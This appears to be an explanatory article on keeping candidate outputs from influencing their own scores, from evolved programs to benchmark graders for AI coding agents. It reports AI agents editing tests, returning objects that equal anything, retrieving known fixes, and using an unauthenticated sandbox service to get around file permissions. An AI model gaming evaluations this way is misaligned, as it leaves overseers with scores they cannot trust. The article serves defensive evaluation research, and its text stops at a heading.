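# Isolated graders and narrow output channels: keeping outputs from influencing their own evaluation

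## How a candidate output can affect its own score

Many computational methods generate a number of possible outputs, score each one, and keep the best. Evolutionary algorithms design programs and electronic circuits this way. Similarly, AI developers sometimes sample several answers from a language model and return the one that a scoring program rates highest. Reinforcement learning also relies on scores, strengthening whatever behaviour led to a high one.

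Scoring candidate outputs works only if the score measures their quality. If an output can change how the scoring works, the highest score may go to the output that interfered most successfully, which may not be the best one. Engineers and AI safety researchers have proposed two kinds of protection. One isolates the grader, for example by making its files read-only, hiding its expected answers or running it on a separate machine. The other limits what an output can do, for example by reading a program instead of running it, or by allowing an AI system only to answer questions, perhaps from a short list or with a single yes or no. Researchers call an AI system restricted to answering questions an oracle. Both kinds of protection aim for a score that an output can influence only by being good.

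### Pure selection

A programmer might ask a code generator for 16 versions of a routine that sorts lists of numbers. The generator is the producer, and the 16 programs are the candidates. A grader runs each candidate on test lists and scores it by the share of results that match the expected answers. The programmer keeps the candidate with the highest score. "Grader" here means everything involved in assigning the score: the test code, the file of expected answers, the tools that run the programs, the clock that times them, and any person or AI model that reads the results.

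The score is m(x, w), where x is the candidate and w is the state of the grader. Selection is pure when w is the same for every x. The programmer then compares m(x₁, w), m(x₂, w) and so on up to m(x₁₆, w), and any difference between two scores comes from a difference between the two programs. In an impure process, w differs from candidate to candidate, so the programmer compares m(x₁, w₁) with m(x₂, w₂). A higher score for x₂ may mean that x₂ sorts better, or only that the grader gives higher scores in state w₂ than in state w₁.

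A grader's scores can also change without any influence from the candidates. Weimer (2013), in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, gives the example of a software test that passes only if the current date falls before 31 December 2012. A grader that includes this test will give the same program different scores on 30 December and 1 January. Selection across the two days then depends on the date as well as the program, and the programmer cannot compare the scores.

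Noninterference, a concept from computer security, comes close to purity. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in 1982, and *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restated it compactly. The definition divides a computer system into domains, such as users or programs. Domain u is noninterfering with domain v if nothing u does can affect the outputs v gets afterwards. Formally, for any sequence of actions α, purge(α, v) is the sequence that remains after deleting every action from a domain that isn't permitted to influence v. The system is secure if v always gets the same output after α as after purge(α, v).

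We can apply this to the 16 sorting programs by recording everything they did during grading, deleting the actions of programs 1 to 15, and grading program 16 again. If its score changes, at least one of the others had interfered with the grader. The formalism also helps us decide how strictly to read "the same w". Rushby groups together all the states that look identical to a given domain, so a candidate does not make selection impure by adding a line to a log file that the grader never reads.

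Program 16's influence on its own score poses a harder problem. Plain noninterference would forbid it to influence the grader at all, so its score could not depend on how well it sorts. Purity requires that a candidate influence its score only through the measurement. Rushby calls policies of this type channel control. The standard example is an encryption device that receives plain messages on one side and sends out encrypted messages on the other. Information may cross only through the encryption unit, or through a bypass for the address headers that the network has to read. In a selection process, the permitted path runs from the candidate through the measurement to the score. The policy forbids any direct path from the candidate to the score, and any path from the candidate to the parts of the grader on which later scores depend.

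Checking policies like these doesn't require examining every history a system could have. For basic noninterference, a theorem dating back to Goguen and Meseguer reduces the problem to conditions on single steps, including that no action by a forbidden domain changes the protected domain's view of the state. But Goguen and Meseguer's first proposal for channel control was incorrect, and Rushby credits Haigh and Young with the first satisfactory definition while arguing that their accompanying theorem is wrong. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues later compared the noninterference specifications of a range of formally verified systems and found that they differ, often in small ways that make it harder to determine what each one implies for security. Readers therefore learn little from a description of a grader as "isolated" unless it specifies which influences the isolation excludes.

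### Three ways to break purity

Candidates can break purity by altering the grader, by misleading whoever or whatever interprets them, or by changing the quantity that the grader measures.

The most direct way for a candidate to affect its own score is to alter the grader. A sorting program running with ordinary permissions can write to files, which may include the expected answers. It may also be able to change the tools the grader calls or the memory where the grader keeps its totals. Accidental damage of this sort is common enough that engineers expect it. Weimer describes several examples from GenProg, a 2009 system that repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of them. Some candidates killed the command shell that had launched them. Others allocated so much memory that the operating system began killing processes at random, including GenProg itself.

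Misleading content can cause a wrong verdict wherever a grader has to interpret a candidate, even if every file is intact. The grader might be a person reading an essay, a language model reviewing code, or a script reading a status message. For example, a comment inside a sorting program might lead a model reviewer to treat the code as having already passed inspection. Weimer describes a mechanical version in which two layers of testing software encoded test results differently, so a program that always crashed was recorded as passing.

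The definition treats these two similar examples differently, depending on what counts as part of w. The reviewer's standard for good code is part of w. If the comment has replaced that standard, the candidate with the comment faces a different grader from the candidates without it, and selection is impure. In the crash example, w did not change. The grader applied the same faulty reading to every candidate, so the error was in the function m. The two cases will often be hard to tell apart when the grader is a human or a model, because reading a text always changes the reader to some degree.

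Candidates can also change the quantity being measured by affecting the world. Suppose the programmer installs each sorting program in a live service for a week and counts complaints from users. A version so slow that most users leave will draw few complaints in the second half of its week, and the next version will face a smaller and more patient audience. The users are part of the grader, and the slow version has changed who they are. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give an example from engineering. A regulator who uses a model of wind speed to decide where to build windmills has to remember that windmills slow the wind. If enough of them go up in one area, the measurements that justified building there stop being valid.

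### A pure grader can still apply a weak criterion

A pure grader can still use a poor test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The researchers' tests checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's solution was a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The grader was in the same state for this candidate as for all the others, and it applied its test correctly, but the test was a weak criterion for what the researchers wanted.

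The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Weimer reports that more tests led to a better repair of the sorting program. In another early experiment, GenProg was given five tests and a small web server with one bug, and it removed the whole feature that contained the bug. Adding a sixth test was enough to produce a high-quality repair. More tests would not help, however, against a candidate that can overwrite the test results. The empty list was a different problem, which isolation would not have prevented. Rushby's formalism makes the same separation. The policy for the encryption device specifies which components information must pass through, and what those components must do with the information is a separate problem.

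A complete criterion is usually impossible to write. In their 2025 retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, GenProg's developers Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues point out that tests are partial by nature, and that it is always possible to write a program that satisfies a partial specification without meeting the full one. Weimer suggests some simple checks to catch the worst cases, such as asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes would pass.

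One case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues shows how a weak criterion can undermine an isolated grader. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To hold their replication rate constant, he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when those inputs appeared. Ofria then made the test inputs match the random inputs of the normal environment. Organisms evolved that performed the relevant tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance and replicated faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by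 tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment. Nothing in the account suggests that any organism interfered with the test environment. The measurements were still misleading because organisms could behave differently there than in the normal environment.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind it, and purity and adequacy correspond roughly to two halves of their typology. Two of the mechanisms require only selection. In the regressional variant, the measure M equals the goal G plus random error, so choosing the highest M also means choosing a lucky error. In the extremal variant, selection leads into a region where the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds.

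Pure selection leaves both problems in place. To quantify the first, suppose that true quality and measurement error among the 16 sorting programs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point. The winner will then score about 2.5 points above the mean on average. Half of that lead comes from true quality and half from measurement error.

In the causal variant, an action changes how the metric M and the goal G are connected. The simplest form is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, in which someone sets M directly and leaves G unchanged, as when a teacher changes the grades. In the adversarial variant, an agent with its own goals causes the failure. Purity protects against candidates that manipulate the metric, whether or not an agent with a motive is behind them.

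### Tampering by blind evolution

A producer can tamper with its grader without intending to. In two historical cases, the producer was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes, keeps what scores well, and has no model of the grader.

In the first case, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a target output, which the experimenters had stored in text files. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations many candidates suddenly achieved perfect scores. The experimenters inspected these programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, which caused the test function to give perfect scores to that candidate and all of its peers. In Weimer's version, the program also produced no output, so both sides of the comparison were empty.

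In terms of the definition, the deletion moved the grader from a state w, in which the target files existed, to a state w′, in which they did not. In state w′, the broken programs scored as well as a correct one would have. The files stayed deleted after the run that removed them, so the scores of all later candidates became meaningless too. If the grader had restored its files after each run, only the deleting program would have gained, and inspecting the winner would have exposed it.

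Lehman and colleagues trace the incident to work described in Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010). The search operated on assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler translates a program, and it only copied, deleted, swapped and recombined existing instructions. Each run used a population of 40 variants for at most 10 generations. Because random edits to assembly code can result in almost any behaviour, the experimenters ran the tests inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. This was meant to protect the host system rather than the grader, and it does not protect a file of expected outputs stored in the same virtual machine as the candidate. The paper also remarks that the fitness evaluation of each variant is independent of the others, which allowed the experimenters to run evaluations in parallel.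 This is close to saying that the evaluation is pure, but it would be false if one variant deleted a file that other evaluations use.

In a later essay, *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, Manheim argued that the causal variant does not depend on extreme optimisation, so a search may end up with such a candidate without much pressure. Someone trying to fill a cup as full as possible may overfill it, which is a failure of excess. They may also break the cup by moving it next to a wall to catch more water, and that can happen at any point.

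Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in a thousand would tamper successfully with its score when run, and that tampering earns a perfect score. If the candidates are independent draws, the chance that a set of n contains at least one tamperer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 1.6 per cent for 16 candidates and 33 per cent for the 400 evaluations in a run of 40 variants over 10 generations. Over a hundred such runs, at least one tamperer is practically certain. If a set contains a tamperer, choosing the highest score will select either the tamperer or a candidate tied with it.

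The second case involves physical circuits. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output alternates at a steady frequency. The target was 25 kilohertz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer configured each candidate on a board of programmable switches, measured its output, and bred new candidates from the best. A network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate stably by chance, so Layzell made the score reward a strong output signal, even if it was only noise, to let the search make progress before any circuit oscillated. In 10 of 20 runs, the search found circuits that oscillated within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

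Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They picked up and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score. The tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, although nobody had designed them to.

The evolved radio is an example of a weak criterion rather than tampering, because the measuring equipment and the scoring formula were the same for every candidate, and the formula rewarded amplification. Some of Layzell's earlier circuits come closer to a failure of purity. They used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as an electrical connection to ground, and they stopped working when the experimenters unplugged it. The oscilloscope had become part of the candidate, so the score was for a combination of the two that would not exist after testing. The notation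 m(x, w) assumes that x can be separated from w, which may be hard to do in a physical system.

These cases show that tampering can happen, but not how often it does. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising. Weimer co-authored that collection, so the two accounts of the deleted files are not independent. Still, a single well-described case is enough to establish that tampering requires no intention. The set of possible programs included one that deleted the target files, the experimenters ran it, and the scoring rule rewarded it.

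### Choosing as a form of acting

The deleted files also blur a distinction that makes selection look safe. Demski's *Selection vs Control* contrasts two kinds of optimisation. A selection process can try any option, gets feedback on each, and commits only to its final choice. An option's quality does not depend on what the process tried before. A control process, such as a missile's guidance system, follows a single path, and every step affects which steps are available next. Demski notes that an objective that depends on a search's own choices could confuse the search, but sets this aside as a curiosity. A grader whose files the candidates can delete gives the search this kind of objective.

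More generally, choosing from a rich enough set of candidates amounts to acting on the world. Suppose that for every action a person could take at a keyboard, the set contains a program that takes the same action when it runs. A grader that runs all the candidates then carries out all of these actions, and a rule that keeps the highest score keeps whichever action raised the score the most. This requires that some candidates can act and that the scoring lets them. Candidates that are lists of 16 numbers are unlikely to meet the first condition, and a grader that reads programs as text without running them may not meet the second. Even then, someone will presumably use the winning candidate, and preventing side effects during scoring does not limit the effects of that use.

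How well any protection works therefore depends on two quantities. One is expressiveness, meaning how much a candidate can say or do. It ranges from a choice from a short list, which can be measured in bits (picking one of 16 options takes 4 bits), to a program that runs with access to files and a network. Expressiveness largely determines whether the option set contains a tampering candidate, but it also makes candidates useful. Schulte and colleagues moved from source code to assembly code because the finer edits could repair bugs that source-code edits could not, but those finer edits could also cause arbitrary code to run on the test machine. Bird and Layzell describe a similar trade-off for circuits, where constraining the evolutionary process makes the results easier to understand but gives up any advantages that unconventional designs might have had.

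People can easily underestimate how much an output can do in a restricted format, because its effect depends on the programs that interpret it. In 1997, a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Players could output only the coordinates of their next move. According to Lehman and colleagues, one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

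The other quantity is the producer's capability, or how good it is at finding candidates that score highly by whatever means. Expressiveness determines which candidates are in the option set, and capability affects how soon the producer proposes any particular one. In the arithmetic above, a more capable producer may raise the one-in-a-thousand figure if it aims for the score by any route, or lower it if it reliably aims for what the programmer wanted. Blind evolution is near the low end of capability because it has no foresight and must produce a tampering candidate by chance before selection can favour it. An AI agent that can read the grader's code and reason about it could search for such a candidate deliberately, including one that depends on several steps that random variation would almost never combine.

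## Read-only and hidden test files

Most operating systems let an administrator set separately who may read a file and who may change it. Read-only test files stop a producer from changing the tests, while hidden test files stop it from reading them. In computer security, these aims fall under integrity (preventing unauthorized changes to data) and confidentiality (preventing unauthorized access to it).

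A producer with read-only access can still study the tests. In the sorting example, it could write a program that recognises the test lists and returns the stored answers. The file of expected answers is unchanged and the grader's state w is the same for all 16 candidates, so selection is still pure. But the test has become a weak criterion, because a program can pass it without sorting.

Hiding the tests makes this much harder, because a producer can't easily tailor a candidate to test lists it has never seen. But hiding them doesn't keep w fixed. A program can delete or overwrite a file without knowing its contents, as the evolved program did when it deleted its target files.

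Permissions also don't fully protect test files. On Unix-like systems, permission to delete a file depends on the folder that contains it, so a program can still delete a read-only file in a writable folder. Programs that run as administrator can override most permissions. Evaluators can rely less on permissions by keeping a clean copy of the tests elsewhere and restoring it before scoring.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

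A passing score usually doesn't show whether a model cheated, which makes it hard to measure how well these protections work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem with tests that contradict the written task, so any pass means that the model departed from that task. A language model produced these tests by altering ones from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require a prime-number checker to report that 7 is not prime. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. Models were instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw.

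*ImpossibleBench* contains 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version. For SWE-bench, the researchers confirmed that the altered tests rejected both the project's real fix and an empty change, and discarded tasks that failed this check.

When models could read and edit the tests, they cheated often on SWE-bench. In the one-off version, the pass rates were 76 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5, 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 48 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, and 39 per cent for OpenAI's o3. In the conflicting version, GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and o3 each passed about half of the tasks. Cheating was much rarer on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off tasks.

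Zhong and colleagues found four methods of cheating. Some solutions edited the tests. Others recognised a particular test and returned its expected answer. Some counted calls so that they could return different results for the same input, and some returned a special object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. Only editing the tests requires permission to change them.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to handle unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Tests often contain details that a written description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message, and running them helps a programmer find mistakes.

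Read-only access restored honest performance and prevented models from passing by editing tests. In this condition the researchers also reverted any changes to the tests before scoring. The benefit depended on how each model tended to cheat. In the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79 per cent of cheating by the Claude models and by Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 per cent of the time, so the three methods other than editing made up more than 42 per cent of their cheating. Read-only files would not have prevented that share. They could also reduce cheating by less than the share due to editing, because a model that can't edit the tests may switch to another method.

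Instructions also had a large but uneven effect. On the conflicting contest problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 per cent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a similar change only reduced it from 66 to 54 per cent. Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate there from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Because instructions work by influencing what a model attempts, evaluators have to measure the effect of instructions again for each model and task. Restoring the original tests before scoring prevents edited tests from affecting the score, whatever the model attempts.

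These rates don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work, because the tasks were designed to make honest success impossible. In *EVILGENIE*, a separate benchmark, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) point out that many of the cheats in *ImpossibleBench* were corrections of a wrong test. A programmer might welcome such a correction if the instructions hadn't forbidden it, but the motive makes no difference for grading.

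### What six isolation mechanisms remove

File permissions are only one way to isolate a grader. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much reward hacking each of six common mechanisms would have prevented if used alone. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, whether by tampering or by exploiting a weak criterion. The data came from three public benchmarks that test AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take many steps. Human annotators examined 456 runs and found reward hacking in 314. They divided these 314 runs into 419 episodes, each following a separate causal route, across 178 task packages. A package contains a task's instructions, files and grader.

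For each episode, the researchers asked whether a mechanism would have made the agent's route impossible. They sorted the weaknesses along each route into seven "integrity dimensions". Here, "integrity" has a broader meaning than above and includes keeping answers secret. The table describes each dimension and the mechanisms that reduced exposure to it.

| Dimension | What it requires | What reduced exposure |
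|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected data, such as expected answers | Separate grader, hidden files, unprivileged user |
| Authority | The agent can't change anything that belongs to the grader | Separate grader, unprivileged user, read-only files |
| Handoff | Only the files that the task asks for pass from the agent to the grader | Separate grader; read-only files narrowed some routes |
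| Reward provenance | The reported score comes from the trusted grader | Separate grader; read-only files narrowed some routes |
| Failure handling | A crash, timeout or unreadable result counts as a failure | None |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't give away protected data or affect later runs | Separate grader |
| Semantic adequacy | Passing means that the agent did what the benchmark intended | None |

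Making task files read-only removed about a third of the exposure on authority. The remaining routes included changing the grader's software environment, making changes through a running service, and submitting work that itself interfered with grading. Hiding the grader's files until scoring achieved most of the reduction in observation exposure that a separate grader did, which suggests that most leaks came from answers left where the agent could find them.

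Running the agent as an unprivileged user (an account with few rights) removed roughly half of the exposure on observation and on authority, though the reduction on observation depends on someone having set restrictive permissions on the hidden files. Restricting system calls (programs' requests to the core of the operating system) and blocking outgoing network connections each removed only about 2 per cent. Giving the grader a separate environment was most effective, removing between 82 and 95 per cent of the exposed packages on each of the first four dimensions.

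No mechanism reduced exposure on failure handling or semantic adequacy, because both depend on how a grader handles what it receives. A grader that treats a crash as a pass will still do so on another machine, and poor semantic adequacy means that the grading criteria are weak. Even the separate grader left some exposure on the other dimensions, because an agent can hide something harmful inside the one file it is supposed to submit. In one case, a submitted proof switched off part of the checking that the grader relied on.

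Blocking an early step in an exploit may prevent a later failure. Zheng and colleagues found that seeing protected data was often the first step in an exploit but rarely the last. In 110 episodes, the agent entered through one weakness and produced the result through another. In the most common sequences, the agent first gained control over something belonging to the grader, which let it supply its own score (24 episodes) or trigger an error that the grader counted as a pass (21 episodes). Read-only files could interrupt some of these sequences, even though they don't fix how the grader handles errors.

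The percentages probably overstate the protection against a determined agent. The researchers checked whether a mechanism would have blocked the route an agent actually took, but did not rerun the agents with the mechanism in place to see whether they found another. Also, 146 of the 178 packages in the sample came from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.

### Answers outside the grader

Even if evaluators hide every test file, a model may still be able to find the answers elsewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model finds information that improperly reveals a task's solution, and "grader gaming" for cases where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. This distinction is close to the one between confidentiality and integrity, except that grader gaming also includes exploiting weak scoring criteria.

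SWE-bench and similar benchmarks are particularly vulnerable to contamination because they use bugs that programmers have already fixed. The fix may be on the public web, or in the project's version history if the benchmark's copy includes changes made after the bug was reported. NIST describes cases of both kinds, including a finding by Scale AI that models' performance fell by about 15 per cent when it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks.

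Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a larger audit by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and trains its own models. An auditing agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, without being told which had passed. It concluded that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model had found the fix on the web in 57 per cent of all attempts and in the version history in 9 per cent. One agent found a copy of the benchmark that displayed the hidden tests.

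Cursor then removed the version history while the agents worked, restored it only for scoring, and blocked network access except to approved sources of software packages. The scores on two benchmarks changed as follows, with each model at its highest effort setting if it has one.

| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
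| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The restrictions changed how the models compared as well as their scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by about 15 points with open access, which let the agents look up the answers, and by only 6 with restricted access. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 with open access but lower with restricted access.

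The audit also suggests that Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes it could have found by itself. If 63 per cent of its successes on SWE-bench Pro involved retrieval, it solved about 55 per cent of all tasks that way, yet its score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed off access. Part of that fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

Cursor is a vendor reporting its own measurements, and it has an interest in the result because it promotes a competing benchmark built from private code. But the largest drop it reported on SWE-bench Pro was for its own model. The scores are stronger evidence than the 63 per cent figure, which depends on the auditing agent's judgement. Jain does not compare that judgement with human labels, and other researchers have found such judgements unreliable. When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, an agent's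 transcript and its result, it identified reward hacking correctly 36 per cent of the time.

Cursor's results seem to conflict with the finding in *BenchShield* that a network block removed only 2 per cent of exposure, probably because the two studies used different tasks. Most of the exploits in *BenchShield* happened inside the agent's own environment, whereas every SWE-bench Pro bug comes from a project with a public history. *BenchShield* includes one similar case, in which an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. The agent downloaded the correct groupings from the benchmark's public repository, converted them to the required format, and received full marks from an isolated grader. Another agent solved the task honestly and received the same score. The grader received only the finished answers, which contained no trace of how the agents had produced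 them.

### Tests held back for detection

Evaluators can also show a producer some of the tests and hide the rest. A program that memorised the visible answers should then fail the hidden tests. Gabor and colleagues tested this as a way to detect reward hacking. They gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with tests the agents could read and edit. They held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten.

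Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three used heuristics that work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three heuristic programs written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the problems' tests covered too narrow a range of inputs. Some other programs contained memorised answers but failed even the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results didn't identify them.

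A language model judge did better. On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 caught every known case and raised one false alarm, and adding the held-out tests improved detection only slightly. However, the sample had only 12 true cases among 308 submissions, and contest problems may be unusually easy to judge. In *ImpossibleBench*, model reviewers caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on contest problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

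This result is compatible with the near-zero cheating rate that Zhong and colleagues measured when they hid all of the tests, which left a model nothing to memorise or edit. Gabor and colleagues left most of the tests visible and asked whether the rest could reveal what an agent had done. Held-out tests also come from the same source as the visible ones, so a heuristic that exploits gaps in one set will often pass the other.

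Held-out tests are more useful for choosing the best candidate than for detection. On the clearly specified problems, no program that relied on memorised answers passed all the tests, so requiring a perfect score would have excluded every such program. Held-out tests also take little compute to run, and text addressed to a model reviewer can't influence their results.

Making test files read-only is useful even when a producer isn't trying to cheat. In five cases in the same experiment, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the testing script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. This didn't affect its score, but it would have prevented the grader from testing any other candidates that still needed the file.

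### When the candidate runs beside the grader

The file permissions described so far mainly limit a producer while it works. If a candidate is a program, it also runs during scoring, possibly with different permissions. A program normally has the permissions of the user account that runs it, so if the grader runs a candidate under the grader's own account, the candidate can read and change whatever the grader can. Hiding the expected answers doesn't help then, because the grader must read them to assign a score.

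Zheng and colleagues describe failures of both confidentiality and integrity that occur when the grader runs a submission. In one task, an agent had to write a program that decides whether two mathematical answers are equivalent. The submitted program searched the grader's working memory for the expected verdict. Another task called for a program to plan movements for a simulated two-legged robot. During grading, a function in the submission rewrote the robot's physical model, reducing its mass almost to zero so that nearly any movement would satisfy the checks. The agent had never modified that model while it was working.

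A candidate can sometimes change its test results without modifying the test files. *ImpossibleBench* describes objects that count as equal to anything, which is possible because the programming language Python lets an object define how it is compared. The test file is intact and contains the correct comparison, but the candidate's code decides the result. Zhong and colleagues also mention an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which models replaced the function that the scoring system used to measure time. Restoring the original tests before scoring would not prevent either of these exploits.

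Evaluators can instead run the candidate under a second account with fewer rights and send only its output to the grader. This protects the grader's files, provided that the candidate can't reach them through another program in the sandbox. In one *BenchShield* task, the agent ran as an unprivileged user and couldn't write to the folder that held the graded answers. It got around this restriction when it discovered that the service managing the sandbox accepted commands without a password, and used that service to place a file in the folder. The grader later rejected the file, so the score remained zero.

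The grader also has to read the output as plain data. In 43 per cent of cases, the annotators could not classify the condition that had made reward hacking possible. About a fifth of their notes on these cases describe the same mistake. The grader had loaded the agent's submission from a file format that can contain executable code, so code in the submission could run inside the grader.

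## Graders that run in a separate environment

Zheng and colleagues compared six isolation mechanisms and found that running the grader in a separate environment reduced exposure to reward hacking the most. But a grader that tests a program has to run it somewhere, so "separate" can mean several things. A candidate's influence over its own score depends on where its code runs, where the grader computes the score, and which of those places holds the expected answers.

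### Three degrees of separation

Evaluators usually have an agent work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the code inside it can read, change and contact. Most sandboxes are containers, which have their own files and programs but share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system.

In the weakest arrangement, the agent and the grader share a sandbox, so the tests run among the files, tools and background programs that the agent left behind. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, grades this way. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a shared sandbox as its baseline because that is common practice in public benchmarks. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three frontier models to find shortcuts through 1,968 terminal tasks without seeing the test code.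 The models passed 323 of the tasks (16 per cent) without doing the work. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a later paper by an overlapping team (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports 409 of 1,860 tasks (22 per cent) from the same number of successful runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

Evaluators can instead copy the candidate's files into a clean sandbox, then run the tests and reach the verdict there. This leaves behind any background programs and altered tools. Every candidate starts with the same grader state w, so one candidate can't spoil the scores of the others, as the evolved program did when it deleted its target files. But a candidate can still change w during grading, because its code runs next to the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives SWE-bench as an example. Its grader applies the agent's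 changes in a fresh container and then reads the verdict from the log of the test run. Those changes can include a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that rewrites the reported results.

The strongest arrangement also produces the verdict outside the environment where the candidate's code runs. The code runs in a clean sandbox that returns only its output, and a trusted grader elsewhere holds the expected answers and compares them with that output. Organisers of programming contests have long faced a simpler version of this problem, since a contest entry is a single program, while a coding agent hands over a whole environment that it has modified. A 2021 survey by Mareš of attacks on contest graders recommended keeping the trusted parts of the grader away from submissions and connecting the two through a narrow interface.

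### How SplitBench grades one task

Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench, a framework that decides outside the sandbox whether the agent's work passes. Their running example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The agent has to change the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that the language supports slices with a step. For example, `"abcdef"[::2]` should take every second character and return "ace", and a step of −1 should reverse a list. In DeepSWE, a single test file contains both this expression and the expected "ace", and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code.

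To capture the agent's work, SplitBench first stops the agent's environment and compares its files with the originals. It keeps only the changed files within a declared scope, and these form the candidate. In this task, the scope is the folder with the interpreter's source code, minus its test files and any compiled files left over from development. If the agent has replaced a system tool that the tests would later call, the replacement is outside the scope and never reaches the grader. The program that copies the files has to read data the agent controls, so SplitBench doesn't trust its output either, and checks it against the scope and against limits on the number and size of files.

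Next, SplitBench replays the candidate by copying its files onto a fresh copy of the task's original environment. It builds the modified interpreter once and saves the result as a snapshot. It runs each test, or each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together, in a new copy of the snapshot and then destroys that copy. This prevents one test from affecting another. For example, one Terminal-Bench task asks for a file that works both as a Python program and as a C program. The original tests run the Python version first, in the same environment as the compiled C version, so the Python code can replace the C program with one that prints the right answer. SplitBench runs the two versions in separate environments.

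The trusted grader then sends a challenge, a list of expressions such as `"abcdef"[::2]` without their expected results. For the ABS task, the full set covers 109 inputs in four groups. The agent has stopped working by this point, so only its code receives the challenge. The code can't send it anywhere, because the sandbox has no network connection and is short-lived.

Inside the sandbox, a short program called an adapter runs each expression through the modified interpreter and returns the type and value of the result, here a piece of text, "ace". The adapter contains no expected answers and does not check whether a result is right. The trusted grader then compares each returned value with the stored one. The candidate passes only if every value in every group is correct.

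Only two things have to stay secret: the hidden data (the expected answers and any unreleased test inputs) and a random seed that the evaluator chooses for each run. Where the original tests use random inputs, the trusted grader generates them from the seed, so an agent that has read all the grading code still can't predict them.

### Why a false report of success gains nothing

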